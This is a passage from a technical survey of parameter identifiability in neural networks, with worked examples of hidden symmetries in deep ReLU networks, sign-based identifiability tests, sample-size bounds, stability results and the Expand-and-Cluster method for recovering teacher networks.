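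The identifiable settings also cannot be almost all of them, because the settings with hidden symmetries contain an open set too. Tanh networks and networks with polynomial activations differ in this respect. In a polynomial network, if one generic setting is identifiable, then all generic settings are. For a deep ReLU network, the existence theorem does not guarantee that any particular set of trained weights is identifiable, so one would have to check that network's own boundaries and crossings.

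The theorem also excludes architectures with a hidden layer of a single neuron. Such a layer outputs only one number, and all later layers depend on the input only through that number. The boundaries of later neurons are therefore sets on which the number is constant, and two such sets with different values never cross. Without crossings there are no bends to connect a breakpoint to a neuron. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some of these architectures have no identifiable parameter settings, but that every architecture has at least one setting whose function leaves only finitely many possibilities, apart from permutation and rescaling.

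## Deep ReLU networks whose weights cannot be recovered

A ReLU network with one hidden layer has a hidden symmetry only by coincidence, for example when the weighted rows of some neurons sum exactly to zero. Almost any small change to the weights removes it. Deep networks also have hidden symmetries that survive small changes. The second layer receives only ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so a second-layer neuron can be always on or always off, whatever the network's input.

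Most of the examples below use the first-layer neurons of the previous section, A = ReLU(x₁) and B = ReLU(x₂).

### Neurons that never switch

Suppose a second-layer neuron computes ReLU(−A − 2B − 1), where A and B are the outputs of first-layer ReLU neurons. A and B are never negative, so the neuron outputs zero for every input. Its incoming weights and bias can take any negative values, and its outgoing weights any values at all, without changing the network's output.

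A neuron with positive weights and a positive bias is always on. For example, E = ReLU(2A + B + 1) always equals 2A + B + 1. If its outgoing weight is 3, raising its bias from 1 to 5 adds 12 to the output, and lowering the output bias by 12 restores the function.

An always-active neuron can also be replaced by its sum with another always-active neuron. Let F = ReLU(A + 2B + 1), and suppose that one output uses E and another uses F. Replacing E with ReLU(3A + 3B + 2), which equals E + F, leaves the network's function unchanged if the first output then subtracts F. The function therefore determines what such neurons jointly contribute to each output, up to a constant, but not the individual neurons.

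Gegenfurtner and colleagues calculate how much freedom this leaves in a generic network without superfluous neurons. If the last hidden layer has q always-active neurons and the network has at least q outputs, the weights can vary in q² independent directions without changing the network's function, not counting positive rescaling. With two such neurons, there are four directions, two that blend the neurons and two that shift their biases.

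### A boundary that the second layer hides

A neuron that does switch may still leave no trace of where it does so. Suppose the second layer consists of

P = ReLU(A − B − 1) and Q = ReLU(2A − B − 4).

P and Q each give A a positive weight and B a negative weight, and each has a negative bias. When A is off, both totals are negative, so P and Q are off too. The output therefore has no crease along A's boundary, the line x₁ = 0.

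We can therefore move the boundary by adding t to A's bias and subtracting t from P's bias and 2t from Q's, because their weights on A are 1 and 2. For t = 2, the new neurons are A′ = ReLU(x₁ + 2), P′ = ReLU(A′ − B − 3) and Q′ = ReLU(2A′ − B − 8). The table gives the second-layer neurons' totals before ReLU.

| Input | A | Totals of P, Q | A′ | Totals of P′, Q′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | 5 | 2, 4 | 7 | 2, 4 |
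| (1.5, −1) | 1.5 | 0.5, −1 | 3.5 | 0.5, −1 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | −2, −5 | 1 | −3, −7 |
| (−3, 0) | 0 | −1, −4 | 0 | −3, −8 |

Where A and A′ are both on, the totals are identical. In the last two rows they differ, but all are negative, so ReLU sets them to zero.

A's boundary can move any distance to the left, but only as far right as x₁ = 1, where t = −1. This is because t must be at least each second-layer neuron's bias divided by its weight on A, which is −1 for P and −2 for Q. At t = −2, P's bias would be +1, so P would be on at the origin, where the original P is off.

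In general, Gegenfurtner and colleagues say that the second layer hides a first-layer boundary if every second-layer neuron has a positive weight on that boundary's neuron, no positive weight on any other neuron, and no positive bias. A network can hide at most one boundary in this way. They also prove a converse for generic settings. If at least one second-layer neuron is on somewhere along a first-layer boundary, every generic setting of the same architecture that computes the same function has that boundary too.

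Among generic settings, sliding A's boundary is the only hidden symmetry of this example. Where A is on and B is off, P and Q switch along the parallel lines x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 2, respectively. In a generic network whose first layer is no wider than its input, second-layer boundaries have parallel pieces only where exactly one first-layer neuron is on. The two lines therefore determine the direction of A's weight row and the side on which A is active, but not A's threshold. So we can't infer from the network's behaviour that A detects whether x₁ is positive.

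### Extra flips when the second layer has one neuron

Without Q, there is only one such line, and A's direction becomes ambiguous as well. The following two networks compute the same function:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) − 1).

At (3, −2), the left side gives 3 − 0 − 1 = 2 and the right side gives 5 − 2 − 1 = 2. Both sides equal min(x₁, x₁ − x₂) − 1, or zero when that is negative.

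In the second network, B is active for negative x₂ instead of positive, and A responds to x₁ − x₂ instead of x₁ alone. If Q were present, this change would alter the network's output. Offsetting the flip of B in Q's input would require A to respond to x₁ − x₂/2, but P's input requires x₁ − x₂.

With more first-layer neurons, one first rescales them so that their weights into the second layer are all 1 or −1. One can then flip any neuron except the one with the hidden boundary, by negating its weight row and bias and subtracting its original row and bias from those of the neuron with the hidden boundary. If the first layer has n₁ neurons, n₁ − 1 of them can be flipped independently, which gives 2^(n₁−1) versions of the network. Ten first-layer neurons give 512 versions, and the hidden boundary can slide in each of them.

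### Reading identifiability from signs

For generic networks with two hidden layers, Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that these mechanisms are the only sources of hidden symmetry if the first layer has at least two neurons and is no wider than the input. They call such a network a bottleneck network. Write the second layer as a table with one row per neuron, listing the neuron's weights from the first layer and then its bias. The setting is non-identifiable if and only if at least one of these statements holds:

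- Some row is entirely negative, so its neuron is never active.
- Some row is entirely positive, so its neuron is always active.
- Every row is positive in the column of one particular first-layer neuron and negative everywhere else, so the second layer hides that neuron's boundary.

As long as the setting is generic, only the signs of the second-layer weights matter, not their sizes or the first-layer and output weights. The signs are enough because a generic first layer no wider than the input can output every combination of non-negative values. A second-layer neuron is therefore active for some inputs and inactive for others exactly when its row of weights contains both signs.

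The table shows the test applied to three networks with A and B as the first layer. A vertical bar separates the weights from the bias.

| Row of neuron 1 | Row of neuron 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2 \| −2) | (−1, −1 \| 3) | Identifiable |
| (1, −1 \| −1) | (2, −1 \| −4) | Not identifiable, hides A's boundary |
| (1, −1 \| −1) | (2, −1 \| 4) | Identifiable |

The top row is the example with four hidden neurons from the previous section. The other two rows differ only in the sign of one bias. The origin lies on A's boundary, and with a bias of +4, neuron 2 is on there, so part of that boundary becomes visible in the output.

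The proof compares only generic settings with one another, so when none of the three statements holds, it establishes identifiability only among generic settings. But the dimension count from the previous section implies that the set of generic settings that compute the same function as some non-generic setting has zero volume.

The test also covers networks whose second layer has a single neuron, which Grillo and Montúfar's existence theorem leaves out. With two first-layer neurons, the single row has three signs, so there are eight possible sign patterns. Four of them fail the test: the all-negative pattern, the all-positive pattern, and two patterns that each hide one of the two boundaries.

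### How much of parameter space is identifiable

The sign test makes it possible to calculate how often random weights are identifiable. Suppose that all the second-layer weights and biases are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Let n₂ be the width of the second layer. Each row has n₁ + 1 signs, so the probability that they are all equal is

2 × 2^(−(n₁+1)) = 2^(−n₁).

The probability that none of the n₂ rows has this defect is (1 − 2^(−n₁))^n₂. Some of the remaining settings hide a boundary. For one particular first-layer neuron, all n₂(n₁ + 1) signs must then take prescribed values, which has probability 2^(−n₂(n₁+1)). There are n₁ such neurons, and the second layer can't hide two boundaries at once, so the identifiable share is exactly

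(1 − 2^(−n₁))^n₂ − n₁·2^(−n₂(n₁+1)).

For two neurons in each layer, this is 0.5625 − 0.03125, or about 0.53. Gegenfurtner and colleagues give only a lower bound of 1 − n₂·2^(−n₁) − n₁·2^(−n₁n₂) and an upper bound of (1 − 2^(−(n₁+1)))^n₂. The exact share lies between the two in each of these cases.

| First layer | Second layer | Lower bound | Exact share | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.531 | 0.766 |
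| 2 | 10 | Below 0 | 0.056 | 0.263 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.9902 | 0.9903 | 0.9951 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.376 | 0.614 |

Widening the first layer makes it less likely that all the weights in a second-layer row have the same sign, but widening the second layer adds more rows where this can happen. Near-certain identifiability therefore requires a first layer that is wide enough for the number of second-layer neurons.

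These shares are for random weights, and training may favour some signs over others. If training tended to lower the biases, entirely negative rows would become more common. The test still applies to a trained network with generic weights and the right shape, such as one with 784 inputs and a first layer of 100 neurons. However, it assumes that inputs can take any value, and a neuron with mixed signs might never switch between on and off when the inputs are images with brightness values between 0 and 1.

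### Non-identifiable networks with no superfluous neurons

Removing a never-active neuron removes its symmetry without changing the network's function. But deep ReLU networks can still have hidden symmetries when they are as small as possible. Sussmann's theorem guarantees that tanh networks with one hidden layer have none at that size.

Consider the network

y = ReLU(A + 2B − 2) − ReLU(3 − A − B) + ReLU(2A + B + 1).

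The last neuron is always on, so its bias can increase from 1 to 5 if the output bias falls by 4. Yet no second layer of two neurons can compute y with this first layer. The other two neurons each make a crease, so a two-neuron layer would need one neuron on each crease, with their active sides chosen so that no linear part is left over. Switching the first neuron's active side adds A + 2B to the leftover linear part, and switching the second's adds A + B. The four possible remainders are 2A + B, 3A + 3B, 3A + 2B and 4A + 4B, apart from constants, and none of them is zero.

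Grillo and Montúfar prove a general theorem of this kind for networks with at least two hidden layers, at least four neurons in the last hidden layer, and width at least two in every other layer, including the input and output. Each such architecture has an open set of parameter settings where no neuron can be removed without changing the network's function, even if the other weights are adjusted. Each of these settings still has infinitely many equivalent settings besides its rescaled copies. The construction starts with recoverable earlier layers and adds a last hidden layer in which two neurons are always active and the others create creases.

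Grillo and Montúfar prove that no smaller network suffices by comparing functional dimensions. Removing a neuron from a hidden layer lowers the architecture's functional dimension by at least the combined width of the two adjacent layers. The constructed functions have only two dimensions fewer than the full architecture allows, while every smaller architecture has at least three fewer. Smaller networks therefore cannot represent most of the constructed functions.

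This count includes the blending of the two always-active neurons but omits the exchange between their biases and the output biases. The correct loss is four dimensions, matching the q² formula. The comparison still works if the layers on either side of each hidden layer have a combined width of at least five. In a 3-3-4-3 network, for example, removing a neuron reduces the dimension by seven in the first hidden layer and by six in the second. In a 2-2-4-2 network, removing a neuron from the second hidden layer reduces it by only four, so the two dimensions are equal. The theorem may well hold there too, but proving it would take a different argument.

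### Why checking pairs of layers is not enough

For polynomial activations, identifiability of a deep network largely reduces to tests on pairs of adjacent layers. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that this reduction fails for ReLU, using a network with three hidden layers. A small version has A and B as its first layer, followed by

R = ReLU(1 − A − 2B) and S = ReLU(1 − 2A − B),

and a third layer with the neurons ReLU(10 − R − 2S) and ReLU(10 − 2R − S).

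Every row in the second and third layers has two negative weights and a positive bias. The sign test finds no hidden symmetry when applied to the first two layers alone or to the second and third alone. But in the full network, A and B are never negative, so R and S never exceed 1. The third layer's totals therefore stay between 7 and 10, and both neurons in that layer are always on. Their biases can increase without limit if the output bias compensates.

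The test on the second and third layers misses this because it treats A and B as inputs that can take any value, including negative ones. R and S could then be arbitrarily large, and the third-layer neurons would switch. A valid test has to account for which values can reach a layer through all the layers before it.

### Wider first layers

The same difficulty arises in a network with two hidden layers if the first is wider than the input, since its outputs then no longer take every combination of non-negative values. With a single input x, let the first layer consist of ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1), and let the second layer have one neuron,

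ReLU(ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) − 3).

Its signs are (+, + | −), which would pass the test in a bottleneck network. However, the neuron is on only when x > 2, where ReLU(x − 1) equals ReLU(x) − 1. ReLU(2·ReLU(x) − 4) therefore gives the same output, as does a continuous family of neurons between these two versions.

This mechanism is one of four that Grigsby and colleagues list. In its general form, the values that reach a neuron while it is active lie in a flat subset of the space of possible values, and the neuron's hyperplane can rotate around its intersection with that subset. The list also includes neurons that are never active and later layers that erase detail created by earlier ones, as in the hiding example.

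The remaining mechanism concerns two neurons in adjacent layers that are never on together. For one input x,

ReLU(ReLU(−x) − w·ReLU(x) − 1)

is the same function for every w ≥ 0. When x is positive, the outer neuron is off whatever the value of w. When x is negative, ReLU(x) is zero, so w has nothing to multiply. The weight between the two neurons therefore cannot be recovered.

### How often random networks have hidden symmetries

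No formula like the one for bottleneck networks is available for deeper networks, so Grigsby and colleagues estimated the frequency of hidden symmetries by experiment. For each architecture, they drew 5,000 random parameter settings using a standard ReLU initialisation with small random biases. For each setting, they used many random inputs to compute the rank of the derivative matrix that defines functional dimension. If the rank reaches the theoretical maximum, the network has no continuous hidden symmetry at that setting.

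The table shows the percentage of settings that reached the maximum when the input and all hidden layers had the same width and there was one output.

| Hidden layers | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

For five inputs and two hidden layers of width 5, the bottleneck formula predicts that 85% of networks have no hidden symmetries. The figure to compare with the experiment is, if anything, higher, because the experiment's networks had no output bias, so a single always-active neuron would not create a symmetry. Even one additional hidden layer therefore seems to make hidden symmetries much more common.

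Greater width helped only when the input grew along with the hidden layers. In a second set of experiments, the input stayed at five dimensions, and the share of settings that reached the maximum fell slightly as the hidden layers widened. As before, it also fell with depth.

Grigsby and colleagues suggest that boundaries are more likely to cross when the input has more dimensions, and that greater depth makes the activity of individual neurons more variable, so more of them are never active or erase earlier detail. They offer these as possible explanations that need further study.

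The percentages could underestimate or overestimate identifiability. A finite sample of inputs can miss a small region where some parameter matters, which would make the rank too low. But some settings with the maximum rank may still have distant equivalents.

For some architectures, the distribution of ranks had several peaks, spaced by roughly the width of the network. Grigsby and colleagues doubt that never-active neurons cause these peaks, since such a neuron should lower the rank by twice the width. That figure is right for most layers, but a neuron in the last hidden layer of these networks has only one outgoing weight, so if it is never active, the rank falls by the width plus one. This would fit the observed spacing.

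### Testing whether two networks are equivalent

The polynomial-time equivalence test of Gegenfurtner and colleagues from the opening section also relies on the sign patterns. It works for generic bottleneck networks with two hidden layers. The algorithm removes the never-active neurons, then checks the second-layer signs to see whether either network hides a boundary.

If neither does, the first layers must match up to permutation and positive rescaling. The algorithm then compares the remaining layers as functions of non-negative inputs. These functions are equal exactly when they have the same creases, the same change of slope at each crease, and the same linear formula in one region.

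If a first-layer boundary is hidden in the networks, the algorithm matches all the others and checks whether a single number t accounts for the differences in the biases. When the second layer has one neuron, some of the matched neurons may also be flipped. The algorithm can tell which ones from the side on which each is active, so it doesn't have to try all 2^(n₁−1) combinations.

Without the bottleneck condition, the problem is coNP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose "no" answers have short, easily checked proofs, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. Here the proof of a "no" is an input at which the two networks differ.

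The hardness argument builds on work by Vincent Froese and colleagues on a graph problem. Given a graph whose vertices have k colours, the task is to decide whether it contains k vertices, one of each colour, that are all connected to one another. One can quickly convert any such graph into a ReLU network with one hidden layer whose maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if these vertices exist and at least 1 lower if they don't. For three colours, the maximum is 6 if they exist and at most 5 if they don't. Gegenfurtner and colleagues add a second-layer neuron that is active only when this output is above the midpoint between the two values, which is 5.5 for three colours. The new network outputs zero for every input exactly when the graph has no such vertices, so testing whether it is equivalent to a zero network solves the graph problem.

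The bottleneck condition alone does not make the problem easy either. One can pad the input of a hard example with zero-weight coordinates until it is as wide as the first layer. This changes neither the function nor the difficulty, but the zero weights make the setting non-generic.

For generic networks with a wide first layer, there is strong evidence but no proof. The gap between 5 and 6 allows small changes to the weights, so nearby generic networks should be just as hard to test. A proof would need an efficient, deterministic way to find a suitable nearby generic setting of the weights, and Gegenfurtner and colleagues do not know of one.

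## Wider students, finite data and imperfect fits

Most uniqueness theorems for ReLU networks apply to two networks of known size that agree exactly on a whole region of inputs. In practice, someone recovering a network may not know its width, sees only finitely many outputs, and gets a student with small but nonzero error. The modules here are again single neurons.

### Students with surplus neurons

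A student with more neurons than the teacher can divide the work of one teacher neuron among several of its own. Schug and colleagues extend their equal-width theorem for bias-free ReLU networks to such students. As before, the teacher must have no zero outgoing weights and no colinear rows, and the student must match it at every input. The student's neurons then fall into groups with colinear rows:

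- Every teacher neuron i has at least one student neuron on its hyperplane. Within this group, add the products âⱼŵⱼ of the neurons that point the same way as wᵢ and subtract the products of those that point the opposite way. The result is aᵢwᵢ.
- On any other hyperplane, the same calculation gives zero, so the student's neurons there leave no crease.
- Any remaining neuron has a zero outgoing weight or a zero row and contributes nothing.

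The sum of the products over all the student's neurons must also equal the teacher's sum. Conversely, every student that meets these conditions computes the same function as the teacher. The proof uses the crease-matching argument from the equal-width case but omits the final counting step, which matches each teacher neuron to only one student neuron.

Suppose the teacher has one neuron and computes 6·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂). The following student has four neurons and computes the same function. The last column gives each neuron's contribution at the input (2, 1), where the teacher outputs 24.

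| | Weight row | Outgoing weight | Product | Contribution at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (1, 2) | 2 | (2, 4) | 8 |
| Neuron 2 | (2, 4) | 2 | (4, 8) | 16 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, −1) | 5 | (5, −5) | 5 |
| Neuron 4 | (5, −5) | −1 | (−5, 5) | −5 |

Neurons 1 and 2 together reproduce the teacher neuron, since their products add up to (6, 12). Neurons 3 and 4 cancel each other. If neuron 4's row were (−5, 5) instead, the pair would still leave no crease, but it would add the linear function 5x₁ − 5x₂ to the output. The condition on the overall sum rules this out, because all four products would then add up to (16, 2).

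Signs are harder to recover when the student has pairs of neurons that compute a linear function. A student that matches a generic teacher of the same width has no flipped neurons, but a student with two extra neurons can use them to supply the linear function needed to flip any two teacher neurons. The four-neuron network in the section on one hidden layer, which equals ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(−x₂), is an example.

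A wide student therefore reveals the teacher's hyperplanes and the strength of each crease, but not necessarily the side on which each neuron is active. To recover the teacher, one can merge each group of student neurons into one neuron, drop the groups that leave no crease, and choose the sides so that no linear function is left over.

Martinelli and colleagues describe the possible neurons of an exact student for other activation functions. They build on a 2021 result by Şimşek and colleagues that, for activations with no symmetry around zero, the student contains only copies of teacher neurons and groups of identical neurons whose contributions cancel. With biases, a neuron with a zero row can also supply a constant, which the next layer's bias can offset. Softplus, GELU and SiLU, three smooth relatives of ReLU, are each the sum of a linear function and an even function, which takes the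 same value at t and −t. Surplus neurons can therefore compensate for sign flips in these networks too.

### A rank test for finite data

Describing a ReLU network by its paths helps when the set of inputs is finite. A path starts at an input or a bias and runs through one neuron in each later layer to the output. Its value is the product of the weights along it, multiplied by the bias if it starts at one. The network's output is the sum of the values of all paths whose neurons are all active, with each path from an input multiplied by that input. Stock and Gribonval use this description because positive rescaling leaves every path value unchanged. The outputs also depend linearly on the path values, as long as small changes to the weights do not switch any neuron at the sampled inputs. The 2026 paper *Rank and computation of the pathlifting Jacobian of a DAG ReLU network* covers networks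 whose connections form any graph without loops.

The network a·ReLU(wx + b) + c has the path values aw, ab and c. Its output is aw·x + ab + c where the neuron is active and c elsewhere.

Stock and Gribonval characterised the parameter settings for which some finite set of inputs gives local uniqueness. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2022) gives a test for any particular set of inputs. The test uses the derivative matrix that defines functional dimension, but holds each hidden neuron's largest outgoing weight fixed to remove the freedom to rescale. If the rank of this matrix equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, the setting is locally identifiable from those inputs.

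The test excludes settings in which a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights and bias are all zero, or it switches exactly at a sampled input.

In the one-neuron example, we hold a fixed and need rank 3. An input where the neuron is active gives the matrix row (ax, a, 1), and one where it is inactive gives (0, 0, 1). The sample must therefore contain at least two different active inputs and one inactive input. For the teacher 2·ReLU(x − 1), the inputs 2, 3 and 4 give the outputs 2, 4 and 6. The student 2·ReLU(x) − 2 gives the same three outputs, although its breakpoint is at 0 rather than 1. If we replace the input 4 with 0, the teacher outputs 0 there and the student outputs −2.

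The required rank also sets a minimum sample size. A network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 30 neurons and ten outputs has 25,720 parameters and 90 hidden neurons, so the rank must reach 25,720 − 90 = 25,630. Each input supplies ten numbers, one per output, so the test cannot succeed with fewer than 2,563 inputs.

If the rank is too low, the setting is usually not locally identifiable, but confirming this takes a second rank computation. This computation uses a matrix with one column per path, or about 21 million columns for this network. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues leave open the problem of doing it efficiently.

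Inputs that miss part of the space lower the rank. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives an example in which a neuron's incoming weights and bias have no effect on any sampled output, so the sample contains no information about them. The same is true of the first-layer weights on a pixel that is black in every sampled image, and adding more images in which that pixel is black does not help.

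### When a finite sample identifies every network

The rank test rules out only nearby rivals of one particular setting. For ReLU networks, no finite set of inputs can rule out all rivals of all settings, as Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, show with three hidden neurons. The function

ReLU(x − 0.4) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.6)

is a small hat that rises to 0.1 at x = 0.5 and is zero outside the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. A sample that skips this interval can't distinguish it from the zero function. However many inputs one chooses, there is always room for a narrower hat between two of them.

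Tanh networks have no such hats because they are analytic. Grohs and Trödler (2026) show in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks* that, for an architecture with P parameters, almost every choice of 2P + 1 inputs distinguishes any two different functions the architecture can compute. The inputs can all come from an arbitrarily small open region. The network's outputs on these inputs also determine its weights up to permutation and sign if it meets the conditions of Vlačić and Bölcskei's theorem for tanh, which exclude redundant neurons. The architecture with three hidden layers of 30 needs 51,441 inputs by this count.

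Sarangi and colleagues obtain the same count of inputs for any analytic family of networks, including attention layers with softmax, although this determines only the function, not the weights. They also show that the count is nearly the best possible for a guarantee of this kind. For some analytic networks with q parameters, and for any number of inputs up to 2q − 2, an open set of input choices fails to determine the function.

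Access to the hidden layers reduces the number of inputs needed much further. Sarangi and colleagues show that, for almost all parameter settings of networks with tanh or logistic activations, a generic sample with one more input than the largest layer width is enough. Inverting the activation function turns each layer into a system of linear equations for its weights.

For ReLU networks, Sarangi and colleagues give an approximate guarantee instead. With q parameters and L layers, a random sample of about L·q·ln(q) inputs, times a constant that depends on the desired accuracy and confidence, is enough to ensure that any network that agrees with the teacher on the sample is close to it on average. A narrow hat between the sampled inputs barely affects the average error, but it matters if the error must be small everywhere. Grohs and Trödler cite a result that, for certain classes of functions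 that ReLU networks approximate well, guaranteeing an error of at most ε at every input takes on the order of ε^(−d) samples, where d is the input dimension. For ten dimensions and an error of 0.1, that is ten billion samples, up to a constant.

### Similar outputs from very different weights

A student with a small error everywhere may still have the wrong weights. Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks*, study when this cannot happen. They call a class of networks inverse stable if, for any setting in the class and any function g that the class can compute, some setting of g lies within

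s × (distance between the two functions)^α

of the original setting, for fixed positive numbers s and α.

Inverse stability fails for ReLU networks if the distance between functions is the largest difference between their outputs. One of the examples by Berner and colleagues is

k·ReLU(kx₁) − k·ReLU(kx₁ − x₂/k²).

For inputs between −1 and 1, this function stays within 1/k of zero. But each of its two creases changes the slope by about k², so any network with two hidden neurons that computes it has a weight of at least k. With k = 100, the outputs are within 0.01 of those of a network whose weights are all zero, but some weight differs by at least 100. According to *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender found such sequences for every activation function in practical use, not just ReLU, and every architecture with at least three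 neurons in its first hidden layer.

The two functions in this example have similar values but very different slopes. Berner and colleagues therefore use a Sobolev norm, which takes the larger of the greatest difference in output and the greatest difference in slope. This excludes the example, but it does not restore stability by itself. Consider these two networks, where δ is a small positive number:

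f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − (1 − δ)x₂),

g(x) = ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(−x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + (1 − δ)x₂).

The outputs of f and g differ by exactly δx₂. With δ = 0.001, their slopes differ by 0.001 everywhere, and their outputs differ by at most 0.001 for inputs between −1 and 1. Both networks are identifiable, because no group of neurons has products that sum to zero. However, f has the row (0, 1), while the rows of g are (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 0.999), so some weight differs by at least 1 whatever the order of the neurons.

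The networks in this comparison are balanced, meaning that the largest entry of each row has the same size as the neuron's outgoing weight. Without such a rule, shrinking all the rows and enlarging the outgoing weights could make the two networks look almost the same.

Berner and colleagues restore stability for bias-free networks with one hidden layer by imposing three restrictions:

- The network is balanced.
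- No two non-zero rows point in the same direction.
- The last two entries of every row are positive.

The last restriction excludes flips because it prevents any row from being the opposite of another. It would also exclude many useful functions, so they append the constants 1 and −1 to every input and add one hidden neuron to make all the original functions available again. Under these restrictions, a slope error of e guarantees that some set of weights computing the student's function is within 4√e of the teacher's weights. A slope error of 0.0001 thus allows weight errors of up to 0.04. Training data normally contain outputs, not slopes, so an experimenter can't determine e from the training loss.

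Grohs and Trödler prove a stability theorem for tanh networks with any number of layers that applies directly to sampled outputs. It covers any bounded set of weights that stays a positive distance from the redundant settings. If the measurement error is at most ε and the student's fitting error is at most η at each of the 2P + 1 inputs, the student differs from the teacher by at most (ε + η)/c throughout a chosen bounded region, where the positive constant c depends on the sample and the set of weights. Their full-rank result also implies a bound of the same form for the weights, up to reordering and sign flips. But c may be tiny, and the theorem gives no way to calculate it, so an experimenter can't use the bound to work out how small the error has to be.

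Rounding the outputs can alone make recovery require many samples. Grohs and Trödler proved that for some classes of tanh networks with rounded outputs, no method can guarantee an average error that shrinks faster than a fixed power of the number of samples. This limit holds up to a sample size that can grow exponentially with depth.

### Noise and nearly colinear rows

The exact theorems depend only on whether rows are colinear, but with noisy data it also matters how close to colinear they are. Bakshi, Jayaram and Woodruff (2018), in *Learning Two Layer Rectified Neural Networks in Polynomial Time*, measure this by the condition number of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector in the span of its rows, divided by the smallest. For the rows (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), which are nearly but not exactly colinear, the condition number is about 200.

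Bakshi and colleagues' algorithm recovers a ReLU network with one hidden layer from randomly drawn Gaussian inputs. The hidden neurons' incoming weight vectors must be linearly independent, and so must their outgoing ones, which requires at least as many outputs as hidden neurons. Without noise, the algorithm first estimates the weights and then solves linear equations to obtain them exactly, up to permutation and positive rescaling. With random noise that averages to zero, it recovers them to within any chosen error ε. The number of samples grows polynomially with the network's size, the condition numbers of its weight matrices and, in the noisy case, the noise level and 1/ε. They also show that the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to the condition number of the first-layer weights, so any algorithm needs many samples when the incoming weight vectors are nearly collinear.

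The assumption about the inputs matters too. With arbitrary inputs and fewer independent outputs than hidden neurons, just deciding whether a network fits the data is NP-hard, even with two hidden neurons. With Gaussian inputs and too few outputs, Bakshi and colleagues have an algorithm, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

*Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (2026) concerns one such case, networks with a single output and positive outgoing weights. One of its lemmas bounds the samples needed to estimate a matrix the algorithm uses to search for a hidden neuron's row. The bound grows as d²k²/λ², apart from other factors, for a network with d inputs and k neurons. Here λ measures how much the neuron contributes to the output, so neurons that contribute less take more data to find.

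### Finding the weights by training

Even with enough data, training still has to find the right weights. Grohs and Trödler prove that two standard methods, gradient descent and Gauss–Newton, converge to the teacher's weights in a tanh network if the outputs are exact and the starting point is close enough. They do not show how to find such a starting point.

The Expand-and-Cluster method of Martinelli and colleagues avoids this problem by training students that are too wide and then removing the surplus neurons. An exact student has to represent every teacher neuron, while its surplus neurons can take many forms. Neurons that recur in several independently trained students are therefore probably the teacher's. The method has four steps:

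1. Train students of increasing width for a short time until one is wide enough to reach a near-zero loss.
2. Train several students of that width on the teacher's outputs, taken before the softmax step that turns them into probabilities.
3. Collect the first-layer weight vectors of all the students and group similar ones. Discard groups that are too small or whose members point in different directions. From each remaining group, keep the vector that belongs to the student with the lowest loss.
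4. Fine-tune all the recovered weights on the original data.

Before grouping, the method applies a common sign convention to all vectors, because a student can learn a vector with either sign. For ReLU, it compares only the vectors' directions, because their lengths are arbitrary. If the teacher has several hidden layers, the method uses the outputs of the recovered layer as new inputs, trains new students with one layer fewer, and repeats the grouping.

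For ReLU, GELU and softplus, the method does not determine the signs of the weight vectors. It instead fits a linear function and a constant that correct for any wrong signs.

Martinelli and colleagues first tested the method on 150 artificial teachers with one hidden layer, 2 to 32 inputs and 2, 4 or 8 hidden neurons. They chose weights that gave many parallel hyperplanes, to make the functions hard to learn. They used the activation function softplus(x) + logistic(4x) because it has no symmetry around zero. For one teacher with four inputs and four hidden neurons, none of 20 students of the same width reached zero loss, but the method recovered the teacher from students at least twice as wide.

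With students four times as wide as their teachers, the method recovered 118 of the 150 teachers, with a final error of at most 10⁻¹⁴. Seven of the 118 recovered networks had up to four extra neurons. Training was hardest when the teacher had many hidden neurons relative to its number of inputs. More training time helped with the hardest teachers, so at least some of the failures seem to come from optimisation rather than a lack of information.

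The next tests used 15 teachers trained to classify images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothes (FashionMNIST) or everyday objects (CIFAR10). The students were again four times as wide as their teachers. The table shows some of the results, with the average cosine distance between matched weight vectors converted to an angle.

| Images | Activation | Teacher's neurons | Recovered neurons | Output error (RMSE) | Angle between weight vectors |
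|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | tanh | 128 | 133 | 0.0017 | 0.9° |
| MNIST | ReLU | 64 | 72 | 0.0082 | 1.7° |
| FashionMNIST | tanh | 64 | 71 | 0.0003 | 0.6° |
| FashionMNIST | softplus | 64 | 82 | 0.0037 | 3.1° |
| CIFAR10 | softplus | 64 | 68 | 0.0071 | 9.6° |
| CIFAR10 | ReLU | 64 | 123 | 0.0023 | 4.0° |

The abstract reports less than 10% too many neurons, but this holds for only 10 of the 15 teachers. In the worst case, the CIFAR10 teacher with ReLU, the recovered network had almost twice as many neurons as the teacher. Its output error was still lower than that of the network recovered from the MNIST teacher with ReLU, so a low output error did not indicate that the method had found the right number of neurons. A low output error does not guarantee accurate weights either. The network recovered from the CIFAR10 teacher with softplus had a lower output error than the one recovered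 from the MNIST teacher with ReLU, but its weight vectors were off by more than five times the angle.

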